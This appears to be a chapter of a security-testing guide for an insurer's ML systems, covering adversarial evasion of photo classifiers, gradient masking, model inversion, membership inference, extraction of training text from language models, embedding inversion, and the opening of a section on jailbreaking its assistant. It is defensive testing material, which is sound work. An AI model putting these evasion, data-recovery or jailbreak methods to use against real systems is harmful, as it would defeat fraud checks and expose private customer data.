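An outsider can't compute gradients directly but can estimate them if the system returns a score. One way is to change each pixel value slightly, one at a time, and measure how the score changes. A 224 by 224 color photo has 150,528 values, so estimating a single gradient this way would take about 150,000 queries, more than the criminal group's budget for a month. Practical methods change many values at once in random patterns, or skip the gradient and keep whichever random changes lower the score, so the best of them need fewer than the 1,000 queries mentioned earlier.

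Some systems return only a decision. Vassilev and colleagues describe the Boundary Attack as the first method for attacking such systems. It starts from a photo that already passes and moves towards the doctored photo in small random steps, rejecting any step that would get the photo flagged. If the attack succeeds, the result looks like the doctored photo but still passes. A later method, HopSkipJump, needs fewer queries because it estimates which way the boundary runs.

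At the insurer, every such query would be a claim, and the answer would come days later. Even the criminal group, with its 200 logins, would struggle to hide a thousand claims with nearly identical photos.

An attacker can avoid the queries altogether with a transfer attack, which runs PGD on a substitute model and uses the resulting inputs against the target. This often works because models trained separately on the same task learn overlapping decision boundaries, but how well it works depends on the substitute. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 50.0% accuracy when they attacked it directly, and 64.2% when they attacked it through an independently trained copy with the same number of steps. Through a copy with ordinary training, it kept 86.0%. Attackers can make success more likely by finding a change that works on several substitutes at once.

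Universal changes are single fixed patterns that cause errors when added to most images, and Vassilev and colleagues note that they also transfer between networks. One skilled person could compute such a pattern and sell it as a photo filter. The insurer's fraudster, who knows no machine learning, would then have a gradient-based attack, so the team should test at least one transfer attack even though its attacker table doesn't list that ability for the fraudster.

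### What the altered input still has to do

The insurer's portal resizes every photo and saves it as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, and an alteration of 3/255 is mostly fine detail. Testers who feed altered pixels straight into the model are testing an attack that no claimant can carry out. They should upload each altered photo through the portal and count it only if it still passes.

They can also make the alteration more likely to survive whatever the portal does to the photo. At each step of the search, they shrink, compress or brighten the photo in many random ways and average the gradients, a method called expectation over transformation.

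Attackers have less room to change other kinds of input. A malicious program, for example, must still run after the attacker alters it. Adding data that the program never uses is safe, but changing an instruction may break it. Vassilev and colleagues describe two studies of network-security classifiers in which attack methods developed for images produced traffic or web addresses that could not exist. Other researchers searched only among changes that kept an Android app intact, and built working malware that evaded detection.

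An insurance claim altered to evade a fraud classifier still has to be plausible. The policy can't begin after the loss it covers, and the items on the claim have to add up to the total. The attacker also controls only some of the fields. A claimant chooses the amount and the description, but not the date the policy started or the number of earlier claims. Before testing a fraud classifier, the team should list the fields an attacker can set, the range of each and the rules that connect them, and then search only for altered claims that stay within those limits.

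Attackers who work through a camera can't set pixels directly, so they alter physical objects. Researchers have printed patterned spectacle frames that let the wearer evade a face-recognition system or pass as someone else, and have put black and white stickers on road signs that made a classifier misidentify them. These objects have to work at different distances, angles and light levels, so expectation over transformation is useful here too.

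Real fraudsters have used simpler methods than printed spectacles. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man used various wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me, the face-recognition service mentioned earlier, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Before trying printed spectacles, the insurer's testers should therefore test wigs, printed pictures and a phone screen held up to the camera, each in a bright room and a dim one.

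### The order of a test

The team first measures clean accuracy, using the same photos and portal that it will use for the attacks. The figure should match what the engineers already know. If it is much lower, something in the set-up is wrong, such as colour channels in the wrong order, and every later result would be wrong too. Measuring clean accuracy also exposes a classifier that flags every photo. Such a classifier is useless, even though no doctored photo can evade it.

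The tester then runs AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes as the current standard tool. It has no settings for the tester to get wrong. A photo counts as robust only if all four attacks, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists, fail.

Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes. One uses the ordinary loss, whose gradient can shrink to almost nothing when a model inflates all its scores. The other is targeted at particular wrong classes and uses a loss that stays informative in that case. The FAB attack looks for the smallest change that moves an input across the decision boundary. Square Attack doesn't use gradients; it alters random square patches and keeps the changes that help. The targeted version of PGD needs at least four classes, and the insurer's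 classifier has only two, so the insurer has to drop that attack or change its loss.

AutoAttack regularly finds failures that PGD misses. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports the accuracy of a set of ImageNet classifiers under both attacks, using 1,000 photos and a perturbation limit of 4/255. For eleven of them, accuracy was 2.3 to 6 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD with 100 steps. One classifier scored higher than another under PGD (48.4% to 46.0%) but lower under AutoAttack (42.4% to 43.1%), so a buyer who relied on PGD would have picked the weaker model.

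*RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, has used AutoAttack to evaluate more than 120 models. *RobustBench* cites a large study in which AutoAttack lowered almost all the robust accuracies that developers had originally published. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, the published figures were often more than ten percentage points too high.

Developers can tune a defence to a fixed set of attacks, so the team next tries an adaptive attack. The testers read how the defence works, decide which part of it stops attacks, and design an attack against that part. The leaderboard invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks for the same reason, especially where AutoAttack's output suggests that a result may overstate a model's robustness.

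Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues give the fullest account of how to do this in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They begin with plain gradient descent on the whole system, including any preprocessing, and make the attack more complicated only if that fails. Elaborate defences often depend on one or two components, and attacking only those is simpler and stronger. Testers also have to check that a higher loss brings them closer to fooling the system, because otherwise even a perfect search for the highest loss can fail.

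To attack systems that try to detect altered inputs, Tramèr and colleagues often picked a natural image from another class and altered the attacked image until the network's internal representation of it matched that of the natural image. The insurer's testers could do the same, using a genuine photo of a dented door as the image to match.

### Signs that the gradients are misleading the test

A gradient attack can fail because the model is robust or because the gradient is useless. In the second case, called gradient masking, altered photos that fool the model still exist, but the attack can't find them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) traced the apparent strength of many defences to this problem.

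Rounding is a common reason testers can't get a useful gradient. JPEG compression rounds values off, so a tiny change to a pixel usually changes nothing after compression, and the calculated gradient is zero. Testers can instead run the photo through the real compression but calculate the gradient as if compression had left the photo unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation. Randomness in the defence can also make the gradient unreliable, so testers average it over many random draws.

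Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- An attack with many steps does worse than one with a single step. The longer search should win, so it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one, although the white-box attacker knows everything the other does and more.
- An attack with no size limit fails to reach 100% success. With unlimited changes, the attacker can replace the picture entirely.
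- Random guessing within the limit, with 100,000 tries or more, finds altered photos that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger size limit doesn't raise the success rate.

Mądry and colleagues found an implausible result in an earlier paper, which reported 70% accuracy when each pixel value could be changed by up to 0.7 of its full range. A change of slightly more than 0.5 is enough to turn every picture the same flat grey, and no classifier can sort identical pictures. Athalye and colleagues warn that the list of these signs may not cover every case, so a test that shows none of them may still be misleading.

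### How published defences fell

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers all claimed resistance to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers defeated six of those completely and one partly, keeping their changes to the inputs within the size limits the defenders had chosen. Five of the seven had accuracy of 5% or less under attack. The two defences that didn't mask gradients both used adversarial training, and the stronger, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy.

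Testing then improved, and by 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive evaluation. Yet Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 of the defences mentioned earlier using existing techniques, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of an undefended model. Many of the defenders had reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence without changing it to fit their own. One of the 13 defences let only the strongest signals through each layer of the network, so a tiny change to the input made the output change abruptly. This masked the gradient by design, although the 2018 results had already shown that doing so gives little protection.

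A supplier who tells the insurer that its classifier has "passed adaptive testing" should be able to say who designed the attack and which part of the defence it targeted.

### Where robust accuracy stands

In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel) compiled the results for 186 robust models on the *RobustBench* leaderboard. The most robust model on each test scored as follows.

| Test | Size limit | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
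|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 limit of 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 per value | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 78.8% | 62.1% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best accuracy under attack has risen from about 46% in 2017 to 75%, even though the newer result was measured against a stronger attack. But the most recent model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Researchers may have run out of ideas or moved on to other problems, and the leaderboard doesn't show which. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) describes robustness as unsolved even on CIFAR-10 and cites work suggesting that simply scaling up adversarial training is very inefficient. Perfect accuracy is not a sensible target. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports earlier work which found that accuracy levels off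 near 90%, partly because some altered pictures fool people too.

Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered inputs. Bunzel compared each robust model with a normally trained one of the same or similar design, and found an average loss of 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. The most robust ImageNet model is 12.2 points less accurate than the best ordinary one. For the insurer, a loss of that size could mean sending many more honest customers to an investigator.

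All the figures in the table are for one kind of change within one limit, so a classifier with 62% robust accuracy at 4/255 may have almost none against a rotated photo. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark that tried nine kinds of attack at twenty strengths on sixteen models. In the worst case across all of them, the models did worse than random guessing.

### Evidence from working systems

The best recent evidence that these attacks work on commercial products comes from ETH Zurich. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) deliberately used plain PGD. They ran it on public CLIP models, which represent pictures and text in a common form, and altered each picture until its representation resembled that of a chosen target. Then they submitted the altered pictures to systems whose weights they had never seen. They limited the alterations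 to 8/255 in most experiments.

Two commercial detectors of pornographic images had flagged ten explicit pictures with average confidence above 98%. The researchers made 100 altered versions, aimed at pictures of dolls and teddy bears. Neither detector flagged any of them, and both rated them neutral with average confidence above 90%.

In another experiment, the researchers altered photos of ten celebrities so that each would pass for one of the others. Four leading AI models failed to name the real person in 84% to 96% of cases, but named the intended person in only 22% to 54%. Hiding an identity was much easier than impersonating a chosen person. That is mildly good news for the insurer's face model, because an attacker would have to impersonate a specific policyholder to log in as them.

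The attack had limits. Pictures with prominent text, such as medicine boxes, needed an alteration of 32/255, probably because the models read text so well. Some alterations were visible at high resolution, and the researchers chose suitable pictures by hand. But they point out that a real attacker could try several versions in private and publish only the one that works, so their success rates may understate what an attacker could achieve. For the insurer, a scanned invoice is probably harder to alter this way than a photo of a car door.

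The evidence on malware is older and also comes mostly from researchers. Vassilev and colleagues list attacks on a detector of malware traffic, a universal change that got malware past the security company Cylance's model, and an attack on Proofpoint's email filter that used a substitute model. None of these led to known attacks by criminals. Where investigators have caught real attackers, as with the phishing pages and the wigs, the methods were simple. A test therefore needs both crude edits, which the insurer will probably face this year, and PGD on free models, which shows what a competent attacker could already do.

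### A result for the insurer's photo classifier

The figures in this example are invented. The team collects 500 genuine and 500 doctored photos that were not used in training. The classifier passes 480 of the genuine photos and flags 450 of the doctored ones, so its clean accuracy is 93%. The testers then attack only the doctored photos, since no claimant wants a genuine photo flagged. Averaging the results over all 1,000 photos would overstate how well the classifier resists attack.

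For the insider test, the testers use the model's weights and a limit of 4/255 unless the table gives a different limit. They upload every altered photo through a copy of the portal.

| Attack on 500 doctored photos | Still flagged | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 90% |
| One gradient-sign step | 320 | 64% |
| AutoAttack, without the attack that needs four classes | 205 | 41% |
| Transfer from public models | 170 | 34% |
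| Adaptive attack | 35 | 7% |
| Adaptive attack, 8/255 | 5 | 1% |
| Adaptive attack, no limit | 0 | 0% |

The 41% robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack was too high. The transfer attack did better than AutoAttack without using the weights, which is one of the warning signs. An engineer traced the difference to the portal's JPEG compression, which wiped out many of AutoAttack's alterations because AutoAttack had run on the classifier alone. The transfer attack had included random resizing and blurring in its search, so more of its alterations survived. When the adaptive attack took the compression into account, robust accuracy fell to 7%.

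The attack succeeds only if two investigators also accept the photo. They accepted 440 of the 465 that got past the classifier, so the insider succeeded with 88% of all the doctored photos.

For the fraudster test, two testers with photo-editing software and no access to scores had 30 photos each. One succeeded on the twelfth by displaying the doctored picture on a monitor and photographing the screen. She repeated this with ten other pictures, and six passed both the classifier and the investigators. Although 7% is the more alarming figure, the insurer should deal with this attack first because anyone with a phone can copy it.

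## Testing for model inversion: can private training data be recovered?

Every match score from the insurer's face model reveals a little information about the customers whose photographs were used to train it, so an attacker can try to recover those photographs even when the model makes no mistakes. Researchers first demonstrated this kind of leak on a medical model.

### The first attacks

In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) studied a formula for estimating a starting dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on two genes. They fitted the formula to the records of 2,644 patients. They assumed an attacker who could run the formula and knew one patient's stable dose, age, race, height and weight. The attacker also had figures that medical papers often publish, such as how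 common each genetic variant is and how large the formula's errors are.

For each variant the patient might carry, the attacker entered it into the formula, computed the suggested dose and compared that with the real dose. The attacker then chose the variant that best explained the real dose, after allowing for how common each variant was. For one gene, this was right for up to 58% of patients, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common variant. For the other gene, it did no better than guessing.

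The attack was only about 3 points more accurate on patients in the training data than on 853 others, so most of that 22-point gain did not depend on whose records the researchers had used. The formula captures a real link between genes and doses that holds for anyone who takes warfarin. A tester who skipped the comparison with patients outside the training data would have attributed the whole gain to leaked records.

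An attacker can try every possible value for a gene with three variants, but not for a photograph with 10,304 pixels. A year later, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart used gradients instead in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*. They trained three face-recognition models on seven photographs of each of 40 people. Given a model and a person's name, their attack started from a blank image and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the model's confidence in that name. This took 1.4 seconds on average against the simplest model.

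The researchers then asked paid online workers to pick the person out of five photographs, or say the person was not among them. For the simplest model, the workers were right 75% of the time, compared with just under 20% for guessing. The other two models produced blurrier faces, but the workers still did at least twice as well as guessing.

An attacker without the weights had to estimate each gradient from about 20,000 queries, and an attack on either of the more complex models would have taken 50 to 80 days. Rounding the scores to the nearest 0.05 stopped the attack from producing a recognisable face. Fredrikson and colleagues proposed rounding as a simple defence but had not tried adapting the attack to it.

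### A search for the best explanation

The dosing attack and the face attack are both searches for the input that best explains an output:

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;\big[\log P(y\mid x)+\log P(x)\big]$$

Here *y* is the output to explain, such as a dose or a match with a name. *P(y|x)* measures how strongly the model associates a candidate input *x* with that output. *P(x)*, the prior, is how plausible the candidate was before the attacker queried the model. In the warfarin attack, the prior was the frequency of each variant. The 2015 face attack had almost no prior, since any pattern of pixels was allowed. Against a large modern network, such a search tends to produce a pattern that the network matches to the name but no person would recognize as a face.

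Image generators supplied the missing prior. A generator learns from public photographs to turn a short code, typically a few hundred numbers, into a realistic face. The attacker searches through codes instead of pixels:

$$z^*=\arg\min_z\;\big[-\log P(y\mid G(z))+\lambda R(z)\big]$$

*G(z)* is the face that the generator draws from code *z*, *R(z)* is a penalty for unrealistic results, and λ sets the penalty's weight. *Confidently Wrong* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Plug-and-Play Attack (PPA), the usual choice for detailed pictures, carries out this search. PPA first draws many random codes and keeps those that score highest for the chosen person. It then improves them by gradient descent, randomly transforming the picture as it does so. Finally, it keeps the faces whose scores stay high under further transformations.

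The generator also fills in whatever the model doesn't reveal. If the scores carry information about someone's jaw but none about their ears, the generator will base the ears on the public photographs. So a sharp, lifelike picture isn't evidence that the attack has recovered more of the private data.

An attacker who sees only scores can still search the codes. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) describes a method that keeps the codes with the best scores, then combines and varies them. If the system returns only a name, or only "match" or "no match", the attacker can look for small changes to a face that flip the answer, much as in evasion without scores. *Robust Privacy* (2026) credits this method to Kahla and colleagues. The attacker can also train a substitute model on the answers and invert that. Rounding or hiding the scores therefore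 makes inversion harder but does not rule it out.

### Four questions that testers confuse

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) uses the term "model inversion" for attacks on single samples, on classes and on whole distributions, so a test report should state which of these were tested.

| Question | A success at the insurer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker reconstruct a typical member of a class? | Judges recognise a policyholder in a face that matches none of their photographs exactly | Faces made without the model |
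| Can an attacker reconstruct one person's record? | The photo a customer uploaded on 3 March, scarf and all | The closest picture anyone could make without the model |
| Can an attacker infer membership? | A confident, correct answer on whether a given photo was in the training data | The same test on photos the engineers left out |
| Can an attacker make a language model repeat its training text? | A customer's letter, word for word or nearly | The same prompts for letters the engineers left out |

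Most published inversion attacks address only the top row, and NIST's taxonomy defines inversion the same way. *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks* (Li, 2025) measured results one training sample at a time and found that many samples resisted even the most advanced attack.

Inversion and membership tests can also give opposite results for the same model. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* reports that models which had memorised their training data as fully as possible still resisted inversion, while attackers could produce very good reconstructions from models trained with 97% of the pixels hidden. A model that had memorised its data in this way could pass an inversion test but would probably fail a membership test badly.

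### Does the reconstruction look like anyone?

To score thousands of reconstructed faces, researchers usually train a second classifier on the same private photographs rather than ask people to judge them. A reconstruction counts as a success when this classifier identifies the intended person. *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (2023) calls the classifier "a proxy for a human observer".

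In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) argue that a classifier is a poor judge of whether a reconstruction has succeeded. They re-scored 27 published set-ups using Google's Gemini 2.0, a model that accepts images and text. They gave it each reconstruction alongside four real photographs of the target and asked whether the images showed the same person. In one set-up, which used PPA against a common network, the classifier counted 91% of the reconstructions as successes, while Gemini counted 28%. No set-up reached 80% by Gemini's count.

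Ho and colleagues draw their explanation from evasion. An inversion attack searches for any input that the target model labels with the right name, and some such inputs look nothing like the person. The classifier that scores the reconstructions learned the same task from the same photographs, so it tends to make the same mistakes. To check this, the researchers gave it reconstructions that did not resemble their target, and it still accepted 89% of them. It accepted only 0.9% of ordinary photographs of strangers paired with names at random.

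Gemini also makes mistakes. Four people each judged 300 reconstructions, and the researchers kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Measured against those human judgements, Gemini wrongly accepted 15% of the failures in one comparison and 23% in another, while the classifier accepted 44%. The classifier's error rate appeared even higher in nearly all the main comparisons, which treated Gemini's judgements as correct. The classifier does inflate the measured success of attacks, but the amount is less certain. *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025) later adopted the idea, scoring its reconstructions with a classifier, a multimodal model and people.

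Smith, Torp and Breuer reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (October 2026), which doesn't cite this critique. They argue that the usual tests understate leakage because researchers run PPA with its published settings even against defences that disrupt its gradients. When they changed the loss and raised the step size tenfold, measured success on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs, rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59. Against one of the defences that had looked strongest, it rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. Evasion defences have also often looked strong because the attack used to test them was badly fitted.

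Smith and colleagues also scored the same pictures with a second classifier, one with adversarial training, and the results moved both ways.

| Target model and attack | Usual scoring classifier | Other judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, PPA (Ho and colleagues) | 91% | 28% (Gemini) |
| Ordinary model, generator trained on faces in artworks (Ho and colleagues) | 73% | 2% (Gemini) |
| Ordinary model, PPA (Smith and colleagues) | 82% | 46% (adversarially trained classifier) |
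| Adversarially trained model, PPA (Smith and colleagues) | 43% | 90% (adversarially trained classifier) |

The two papers are compatible. A weak search understates leakage and a lenient scorer overstates it, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel. Some of the extra successes that Smith and colleagues report may be the false positives that Ho and colleagues describe, since nobody looked at the faces. The 90% in the last row may also include false positives, because a target and a scorer that both had adversarial training may share mistakes.

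Smith and colleagues found that models which resist evasion better tend to leak more recognisable faces, probably because they rely on features that people can see. If that last row is even roughly right, an insurer that used adversarial training to stop masks and printed pictures from fooling its face model should repeat the inversion test afterwards.

Some defences misdirect the attacker's search. In *Confidently Wrong*, Zhang and colleagues examined three that make a model far too confident. On strangers' faces, an undefended model's average confidence in its best guess was 0.42, while the defended models' averages ranged from 0.60 to 0.90. An attack on such a model soon finds a face that scores almost perfectly, and stops while that face is still very different from the real person's. When the researchers scaled down a defended model's raw scores, which changes none of its decisions,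 the attack's success rate rose from under 30% to 84%. Anyone with the weights could do the same. These defences also create a security problem for a company that uses faces to log people in, because the model can confidently match strangers to customers.

As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues recommend Mixup, which trains a model on blends of two pictures and their labels. In their tests it cut PPA's success from 86% to 11%. Using the same photographs and type of network, Smith and colleagues measured 49% success against a Mixup model with standard PPA and 91% with their adapted attack. Different training settings may explain part of the gap. The insurer shouldn't rely on Mixup until someone explains it.

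### Testing for membership

Membership inference starts from a record the attacker already has. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, a 2016 paper, exploited the fact that a model often responds differently to records it trained on, usually with more confidence.

Confidence alone is a poor guide. A sharp, front-on photo will score well on almost any face model, whether or not the model trained on it. The likelihood-ratio attack, known as LiRA, corrects for this one record at a time. The tester trains a set of reference models similar to the target, half of them with the record and half without, and notes the score that each gives it. The test statistic is then

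$$\Lambda=\frac{p(s\mid \text{record in})}{p(s\mid \text{record out})}$$

where *s* is the target model's score for the record. Suppose the reference models that trained on a photo score it around 6 on the tester's scale, the others score it around 2, and both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The target gives it a 5. That is one standard deviation from the first average and three from the second, so the ratio is e⁴, or about 55, and the photo was very probably in the training data. For an easy photo that scores around 6 either way, a 5 would be no evidence at all.

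Average accuracy is a bad way to summarise the results for many records. For example, a test might cover 1,000 photos from the training data and 1,000 that the engineers left out. If it flags 50 of the first group and one of the second as training data, and guesses at random for the rest, its average accuracy is about 51%. That looks like failure, even though the test has identified 50 people's photos with near certainty.

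The better measure is the true-positive rate (the share of training records the test flags) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of other records it flags by mistake). In this example, the true-positive rate is 5% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Suppose the criminal group has photos of a million people, 12,000 of them customers of the insurer, and gets the same rates. It would flag 600 customers and 988 other people, so 38% of the people it flagged would be customers. A test with true- and false-positive rates of 60% and 40% has a better average accuracy, but it would flag 7,200 customers and more than 395,000 other people. Fewer than 2% of the people flagged would be customers, hardly better than the 1.2% expected from picking people at random.

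### Planted records and a number for the face model

To measure these rates, the insurer needs records it knows were in the training data and a comparable set it knows were not. The engineers therefore use an image generator to create 2,000 fictional customers, each with one ordinary photo and one marked photo that shows something odd, such as a striped eyepatch. They add all the ordinary photos and a random 1,000 of the marked photos to the training data, then lock the other 1,000 away. Because the selection was random, the only systematic difference between the two groups of marked photos is whether the model trained on them.

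The marks are deliberately odd because models tend to memorise unusual records more readily, and the insurer wants to know about its most exposed customers. The engineers train a separate copy with the same code and settings to keep invented people out of the live login system. They need to train a new copy and repeat the measurement after any substantial change to the training. The testers see only match scores, as the criminal group would. They use a separate batch of planted photos to choose the threshold for flagging a photo, because choosing it on the test photos would make the attack look more successful than it is.

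Suppose they get the rates from the example, 5% true positives at 0.1% false positives. Differential privacy turns this into a statement about the training method. A method has differential privacy with parameter ε if, for any two data sets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[\text{train}(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{train}(D')\in S]$$

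Adding or removing one record can't change the probability of any outcome by more than a factor of e^ε. Engineers usually achieve this by adding random noise during training. A smaller ε gives more privacy but usually a less accurate model.

Now let *S* be all the trained models that would lead the tester to flag a particular photo. If *D* contains the photo and *D′* doesn't, the probability on the left is the true-positive rate and the one on the right is the false-positive rate. So

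$$\varepsilon\ge\ln\frac{\text{true-positive rate}}{\text{false-positive rate}}=\ln\frac{0.05}{0.001}=\ln 50\approx 3.9$$

A supplier who had promised an ε of 2 would have broken that promise, because an ε of 2 allows a true-positive rate of at most 0.74%. Many methods provide a slightly weaker guarantee that allows a small extra probability, δ, and for these the tester subtracts δ from the true-positive rate before dividing. The result is a lower limit on ε, so a better attack could raise it, and no attack can show that ε is small.

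Sampling error adds further uncertainty. With 1,000 photos left out, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means one false alarm. At 95% confidence, the real rate could be as high as 0.56% and the true-positive rate as low as 3.7%, which would reduce the lower limit from 3.9 to about 1.9. Even the reduced figure assumes the photos are independent, although they all went through the same training run. A strict audit would correct for this. The insurer should report both figures, particularly if a data-protection authority may read them.

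The warfarin study gives some idea of what such numbers mean in practice. Fredrikson and colleagues also trained private versions of the dosing formula. At an ε of 1 or less, their attack did no better on patients in the training data than on others, but at 5 or more it again did better on patients in the training data. In simulated clinical trials, the versions with an ε of 5 or less raised the risk of death and other harm by a factor of up to 1.26 compared with ordinary practice, so no setting they tried was both private and safe. The study tested one small formula with 2014 methods, so these thresholds may not apply to a face model.

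### Text that language models repeat

The standard extraction test gives a language model the opening of a document from its training data and checks whether the model continues with the real text. *Extracting books from production language models*, a January 2026 paper, applied a two-phase version of this test to four commercial models, using a passage from the start of each of 14 books. In most cases, it recovered at least part of the first chapter before the output diverged from the original. The researchers extracted two whole books almost word for word, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in early 2025.

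They mostly ran the procedure once per book, so the results are a loose lower bound. They don't present the results as a ranking of the four models. The results also don't transfer directly to customer records, because a famous novel probably appears in the training data many times, both in full and in quotations, whereas a customer's letter about a burst pipe appears once.

Test results also depend on how testers define a copy. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) measures the probability that a model will produce a passage with up to five small edits. For one passage, the probability was zero for an exact copy and 86% for a near copy, so a test that looked only for exact copies would have missed it. For *The Great Gatsby*, one of the paper's extraction rates also rose with model size, from 1.2% for the smallest Llama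 2 model (7 billion weights) to 20.9% for the largest (70 billion).

The insurer didn't train the model behind its assistant, and it can't plant anything in the hosting company's data. It would need this test if it fine-tuned the model on old customer letters. The engineers would then add invented letters, each with a random six-digit claim number, and keep a matching set out of the training data. After training, the testers would give the model the start of a planted letter and rank all million possible numbers by the probability the model assigns to them. By chance, the real number would land in the top ten once in 100,000 letters. If that happens for 30 of 200 planted letters, the model has memorised those numbers, even if it never writes one out in full. The letters kept out of training should show no such pattern. If they do, the test is faulty.

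### How much membership tests reveal about large language models

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can tell that a given document was in a large model's training data. LiRA needs many reference models, and most testers are far from able to train even one at the scale of a commercial language model. They have usually used tests that take less computation, such as checking whether a passage is unusually predictable to the model. According to *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025), these weaker attacks are brittle, and their success is close to arbitrary.

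One explanation is that there is little to find. A large model may see each document only once among trillions of tokens, and much of the text also exists elsewhere in slightly different words, so it isn't always clear what counts as "in the training data". The other explanation is that the tests were too weak. Hayes and colleagues tried to decide between the two by running the strong attack, despite the computation it requires. They trained reference models with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion weights, on more than 20 billion tokens of web text.

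The strong attack worked only modestly, with an AUC below 0.7 in realistic settings. AUC is the probability that the attack scores a random training document higher than a random document from outside the training set, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result shows that membership inference can work on these models, contrary to the simplest version of the sceptical view, but it gives little reason for alarm about the typical document.

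AUC is an average, though, so a modest value can hide a few documents that the test identifies with near certainty. Commercial models also have far more than a billion weights. The *Gatsby* figures suggest that bigger models memorise more, but bigger models also train on far more text, and it is hard to know which difference matters more for a document that appears once.

Some apparently strong results come from tests that treat all text from before a model's training cut-off as training data and all newer text as unseen. Such a test can score well by picking up on dates, new names and new slang, even if it detects nothing about the training data. A good check is to run the same test without using the model's output. If it still separates the two groups, they were not comparable.

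A statement from the hosting company that "membership inference tests found no leakage" gives the insurer little assurance unless the company trained reference models or planted records. LiRA would be practical for a model the insurer fine-tuned itself, because producing each reference model would only require repeating the fine-tuning.

### Text recovered from stored embeddings

The search model that picks policy documents for the assistant turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. The insurer keeps these embeddings in a database, which staff may guard less carefully than the documents themselves because the numbers look meaningless.

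An attacker who copies the database of embeddings, the fixed-length lists of numbers that represent each passage, can often recover the original text. The attacker runs their own text through the same search model and trains a second model to convert the resulting embeddings back into text. They then refine each guess by repeatedly embedding it, comparing the result with the stolen embedding and correcting the wording. Short passages are the most exposed because a fixed-length embedding holds proportionally less of a long passage.

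Reconstructing text from embeddings recovers stored documents rather than training data, so the test scope needs to list it separately. The testers embed 500 invented customer letters and give a colleague only the embeddings and access to the search model. She tries to recover names, policy numbers and medical details. For comparison, another tester asks a language model to guess the same details, telling it only that each text is an insurance letter. The language model will sometimes guess details such as "water damage" correctly, and those guesses should not count as leaks.

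### A result for the insurer's face model

The inversion test follows the scope, with 50 volunteers, ten faces in each line-up and 15 right answers needed for a success. It allows 2,000 queries per volunteer. As before, the figures are invented. The judges don't know the volunteers, and the ten people in each line-up are of the same sex and similar in age and colouring. Otherwise a judge could score well with a picture that showed only that the target was a bald man in his sixties.

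| Picture shown to the judges | Right person picked, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Face from the generator alone, matched to the volunteer's age and sex | 6 |
| Reconstruction from match scores, by breeding codes | 13 |
| Reconstruction from match scores, through a substitute model | 19 |
| Reconstruction from the weights | 31 |
| A real photo that was not in the training data | 48 |

The top and bottom rows are controls. The 6 is close to the 5 expected from guessing, so the line-ups themselves gave few clues to the right answer, and the 48 shows that the judges could do the task when the likeness was good. The first attack did not meet the rule, but guessing would produce 13 or more only about once in a thousand tests, so the scores clearly leaked some information. The team built its second attack on the invented customers and ran it only once on the volunteers, so it was not tuned to these 50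 faces.

A scoring classifier trained on the insurer's photographs had counted 44 successes for the second attack, while the judges counted 19. The team reported both numbers and based its verdict on the judges' count. It also listed the results for each person, because they varied widely. The judges recognised nine volunteers in all three reconstructions and 17 in none, and the insurer told those nine before it circulated the report.

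## Testing for jailbreaks: can the model be talked out of its rules?

An attack on the assistant needs only a message, while attacks on the photo classifier and the face model are mostly numerical searches that need a program. A jailbreak works on a language model much like social engineering works on people, as when someone phones a call centre and pretends to be a colleague locked out of an account. The attacker changes what the request seems to mean, who seems to be making it, or what the model has already agreed to, without altering the software.

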